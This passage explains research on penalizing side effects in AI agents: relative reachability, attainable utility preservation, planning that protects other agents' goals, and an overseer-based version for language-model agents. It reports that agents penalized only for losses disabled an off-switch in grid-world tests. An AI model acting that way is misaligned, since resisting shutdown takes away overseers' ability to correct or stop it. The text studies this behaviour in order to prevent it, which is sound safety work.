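Turner and colleagues observe that each baseline makes a different assumption about why the world suits people. The starting state is the right standard if people have already arranged things as they want them, as in Russell's argument for leaving things unchanged. The second baseline relies on processes already under way, such as the belt that brings the sushi. The third allows for people who keep rearranging the world in response to the agent's actions.

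### Counting the states that an agent can still reach

The measure d could simply compare a list of attributes, but then any attribute missing from the list would go unprotected. Krakovna and colleagues instead look at which states the agent could still bring about. They define the reachability of state y from state x as

R(x; y) = the expected value of γᴺ under the best course of action

where N is the number of steps needed to get from x to y, and γ is a number up to 1 that makes distant states count for less. If γ is 1, R is simply the highest possible probability of ever getting to y.

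A simple measure is how hard it is to get back to the baseline. But any irreversible action then incurs the maximum penalty, so an agent that has broken one vase has no reason to spare the next hundred. *Relative reachability* avoids this by averaging over all states:

d(s; s′) = average over all states y of max(R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0)

In words, it is the average loss of reachability compared with the baseline. Gains in reachability don't count.

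If we ignore everything else, a room with two vases, each whole or broken, has four possible states. An agent can reach all four while both vases are whole. If it breaks one vase, it can reach only two, so with γ equal to 1 the deviation is 1/2. If it breaks both, it can reach only one, and the deviation is 3/4. In general, breaking k vases gives a deviation of 1 − 1/2ᵏ. Breaking a second vase adds to the penalty, but breaking an eleventh adds less than a thousandth, so an agent that has broken ten vases has almost no reason to spare the rest.

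This measure uses a list of states instead of a list of attributes. The designer doesn't need to say that vases matter, but the agent's description of the world must distinguish a whole vase from a broken one. The penalty depends on how it does so, much as goals depended on the framing. If the description also includes cracked vases, which can't become whole again, breaking a vase removes two of its three possible conditions, and the deviation rises from 1/2 to 2/3.

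Krakovna and colleagues compared the two measures using a box that blocks an agent's way. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where it stays for good. A slightly longer route pushes it to the side, where the agent can push it back. Neither route lets the agent restore the exact starting state, because the agent ends up on the other side of the box after pushing it back. With the simple measure, both routes therefore incur the maximum penalty, and the agent took the short one whichever baseline it used. With relative reachability, pushing the box into the corner incurs a larger penalty because it makes more states unreachable, and the agent took the longer route.

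The choice of baseline also affected the agent's behavior in the other tests. With relative reachability and the starting state as the baseline, the agent removed the sushi from the belt. With either of the other baselines, it almost always left the sushi alone. In the vase test, the agent put the vase back on the belt when the baseline was the state that would have resulted from doing nothing since the start and γ was below 1. It did not do so when γ was 1, because taking the vase off the belt is reversible and so incurred no penalty.

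These results show that a suitable β exists for each test, but not how to find one. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values of β, from 0.1 to 300, and for each combination of penalty and test they kept the value that produced the best behaviour according to the designer's true preferences. A designer who could measure behaviour this way outside a simulation would have little need for a penalty. The exact calculation also compares all pairs of states, which is impractical in anything more complex than a grid world.

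### Preserving the ability to pursue other goals

Turner and colleagues replaced the list of states with a set of other goals that the agent might have had. Their method, *attainable utility preservation*, relies on the observation that a harmful action often interferes with many goals at once. Spilling paint in a factory makes it harder to achieve any goal that needs a clean floor. If the agent's reward function is wrong, a harmful action probably also interferes with the correct goal.

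The designer chooses some auxiliary reward functions, which can be random. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the most reward that the agent could collect under function i if it took action a in state s and then pursued that function as well as possible. Future rewards count slightly less than present ones. The penalty for an action is

penalty(s, a) = sum over i of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)|

The agent then maximises

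R(s, a) − λ · penalty(s, a) / scale(s)

where R is the reward for the task, λ has the same role as β, and the scale is the sum of the values Qᵢ(s, nothing). Dividing by the scale stops the penalty from depending on the units of the auxiliary rewards.

Suppose an agent has three auxiliary functions, and after doing nothing for one step it could collect 10, 8 and 6 points under them. If it breaks a vase, it could collect 4, 8 and 7. The penalty is 6 + 0 + 1 = 7, or 0.29 when divided by 24. If it walks round the vase, it could collect 10, 7 and 6, so the penalty is 1, or 0.04 when divided by 24.

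The third function adds to the penalty for breaking the vase, even though breaking it makes the function easier to satisfy. Turner and colleagues count gains as well as losses because people may want to switch the agent off. An agent that prevents this keeps its ability to collect all kinds of reward. That is a gain compared with being switched off, so a penalty for losses alone would not discourage the agent from preventing it. Krakovna and colleagues likewise found, using the baseline of no action since the start, that agents penalized only for losses disabled an off-switch, while agents penalized for any difference did not. They add that counting gains makes it harder for an agent to bring about changes that people want.

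Turner and colleagues tested their method in five grid worlds, with one side effect to avoid in each: pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling an off-switch, putting a vase back after rescuing it, and stopping a pallet on its way to a person. The agent earned 1 point for completing its task. The researchers subtracted 2 points for a side effect when scoring its performance, but the agent did not observe this penalty. In each trial they used 30 auxiliary functions, each of which gave every state a random reward between 0 and 1.

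Agents with the penalty generally completed their tasks without the side effects, although nobody had told them what counted as a side effect. Five random functions were enough to achieve this, which Turner and colleagues take as evidence that an agent's abilities to pursue different goals rise and fall together. Otherwise, we would expect to need an enormous number of random functions to find one that resembled "don't have side effects".

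A version that learned by trial and error, without a model of its world, failed the off-switch test. For example, an auxiliary function might give 1 point for each step on which the agent is running, with each later step worth 0.996 times the one before. Under this function, disabling the switch at once is worth 250 points, and doing nothing for one step and then disabling it is worth 249. So the penalty is only 1 point, even though the agent would lose nearly all of the 250 if it were switched off. Comparing two simulated futures, as with the vase on the belt, gives a much larger penalty.

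The scale also makes λ easier to interpret. In these worlds, reaching the goal ends the episode, so the agent can't collect any auxiliary reward afterward. The penalty then equals the scale, so the agent receives 1 − λ for reaching the goal and never reaches it if λ is above 1. Turner and colleagues suggest that a designer could start with a high λ and lower it until the agent does something useful. This is safer than starting low as long as the harmless way to do the task has a smaller penalty than the harmful way, because the agent then tries the harmless way first.

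### Protecting what others could have achieved

Both methods so far protect what the agent itself can still do. Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues (2022), in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, give the example of a tall robot that puts an object on a high shelf. The robot can still reach the object, but shorter people and robots can't. Klassen and colleagues therefore define side effects by what a plan does to others. They distinguish three kinds:

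- A *fluent side effect* is a change in the truth of any proposition that the goal does not mention.
- A *goal side effect* occurs if another agent could have achieved some goal before the plan, but cannot afterwards.
- A *policy side effect* occurs if another agent can no longer achieve its goal in the way it intended, even if another way remains.

In the main example, a robot truck drives to a factory and leaves oil on every square it touches. A beaver and a raccoon can't enter squares with oil. If the truck takes the direct route, it cuts the beaver off from a tree and some wood, and the raccoon from a fountain. The truck can also clean up to three squares. If it cleans the right ones, the beaver can still reach the tree, and the raccoon can reach the fountain by a different path than it had planned. This plan has two policy side effects, and one goal side effect instead of three.

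To find such plans, Klassen and colleagues turn the problem into one of finding the plan with the lowest total penalty, which existing programs can solve. For fluent side effects, the program first achieves the original goal and then checks every proposition that the goal doesn't mention. Each changed proposition adds a penalty of 1, so the plan with the lowest total makes the fewest changes. For goal side effects, the program saves the state after the original goal is achieved, has each other agent try to achieve its own goal from there, and adds a penalty for each failure.

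This handles the omelette differently than a weighted penalty would. The program considers only plans that achieve the goal, so it breaks the eggs however bad that change is, then avoids whatever other changes it can. A don't-disturb constraint takes priority over the goal, so the agent must refuse the task if it can't obey the constraint.

Klassen and colleagues tested the planners on ten problems, plus two copies of one problem with irrelevant objects added. In total across the original ten problems, the other agents had 52 intended ways of achieving goals and 27 goals that a plan could block.

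| What the planner minimises | Changed propositions | Blocked ways of achieving goals | Blocked goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing (standard planning) | 77 | 40 | 6 |
| changed propositions | 50 | 33 | 4 |
| blocked ways of achieving goals | not reported | 11 | not reported |
| blocked goals | not reported | not reported | 1 |

Minimising changes reduced the harm to others only a little. In one problem, it cut the number of changed propositions from six to two but blocked a goal that the standard plan had left open, so making fewer changes can do more harm. Standard planning blocked few goals, so the tests give more evidence about whether others could still achieve their goals as intended than about whether they could achieve them at all. Standard planning took about half a second per problem, while minimising blocked goals took between 14 and 97 seconds, not counting the time to set up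 the search.

Klassen and colleagues replace the list of attributes with a list of other agents and their possible goals, with a weight for each. If the weights are the probabilities that each agent and goal will come next, the planner finds the plan least likely to interfere with the next agent's goal. Somebody still has to write the list, and Klassen and colleagues warn that a robot might disrupt goals missing from it to protect those on it. Their method also considers only the next goal that someone pursues, and assumes that the other agents wait until the first has finished. It needs a description of the world that can express side effects such as a broken vase, but according to Klassen and colleagues, people who write planning problems by hand often leave out the symbols for these.

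### Does the measure need to include human values?

Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that people care much more about being able to reach some states than others. They suggest weighting each state in the average, and an agent could learn these weights from human feedback. Klassen and colleagues hold that whether a side effect is good or bad depends on the people or agents it affects.

A measure might need this information to handle both computer users from the first section, one who treasured her files and one who wanted his deleted. Without it, the measure penalizes deletion equally in both cases, which is wrong for one of them unless the reward for the task reflects the difference.

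Turner and colleagues argue that an agent can do well without such information. They think of a reward function as something designers correct repeatedly after seeing what the agent does. The agent therefore doesn't need to know the correct goal at the start, as long as it preserves its ability to pursue that goal later. On this view, wrongly deleting the first user's files is worse than wrongly keeping the second user's. The second user can still tell the agent to delete his files, but no later instruction will bring the first user's back.

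Learning values also has risks. Krakovna and colleagues expect a built-in penalty to be more reliable than teaching an agent to avoid side effects through human oversight, because what the agent learns depends on how varied its training is. Shah and colleagues' experiments with Alice support both sides. The robot that inferred her values was the only one to pick apples for her, but only the robots with general penalties avoided breaking the vase far from her route.

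A general penalty is most useful where information about values is missing and a mistake would be irreversible. It is less useful when people disagree about which changes are harmful, or when they want a large change that the task's reward doesn't fully reflect. Designers also still make some judgements about what matters when they choose which states the agent can tell apart. For example, random auxiliary goals protect a vase without anyone saying that vases are valuable, but only if the agent's description of the world includes the vase.

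### Adjusting the penalty for language-model agents

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts attainable utility preservation to agents built on language models. These agents edit software and carry out other long tasks, and nobody can list all the states they might reach. Overman and Bayati identify three limits of the original method: it requires the values Qᵢ, it offers no principled way to choose λ, and it gives no guarantee about how often the agent will do something undesirable.

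They replace the values Qᵢ with scores from several overseers, which can be smaller language models or simple rules. Each overseer scores the proposed action and a cautious alternative, such as doing nothing or deferring to a person. The penalty is the sum of the differences between each overseer's two scores. The overseers don't have to agree on what the agent should do, because an action gets a large penalty whenever their scores for it are far from their scores for the alternative.

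The program adjusts λ after every action:

new λ = old λ + η · (loss − α)

Here the loss is 1 if the action turned out to be undesirable and 0 otherwise, α is the rate of undesirable actions the designer will accept, and η sets the size of the adjustments. Suppose α is 5 per cent and η is 0.1. An undesirable action raises λ by 0.095, and any other action lowers it by 0.005. Nineteen acceptable actions therefore cancel out one undesirable action, and λ stays level when one action in 20 is undesirable. If the rate is higher, λ rises and the agent becomes more cautious. Overman and Bayati prove that the long-run rate will not exceed α, provided a large enough λ always makes the agent choose the cautious alternative and that alternative is safe.

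They tested the method on software-editing tasks and on text-based games that record ethical violations. In both, the rate of violations was close to the target. In the games, the agents committed far fewer violations than without the method and still scored well.

This partly solves the problem of choosing λ, which Krakovna and colleagues did only by trying several values and checking the results. But the program needs feedback after each action on whether the result was undesirable, so somebody has to define the loss. If the loss doesn't cover deleted files, deleting them won't raise λ. The guarantee also applies only to the average loss. With a target of 5 per cent and a loss of 1 for every violation, an agent meets the target whether one action in 20 leaves behind a temporary file or deletes an irreplaceable one.
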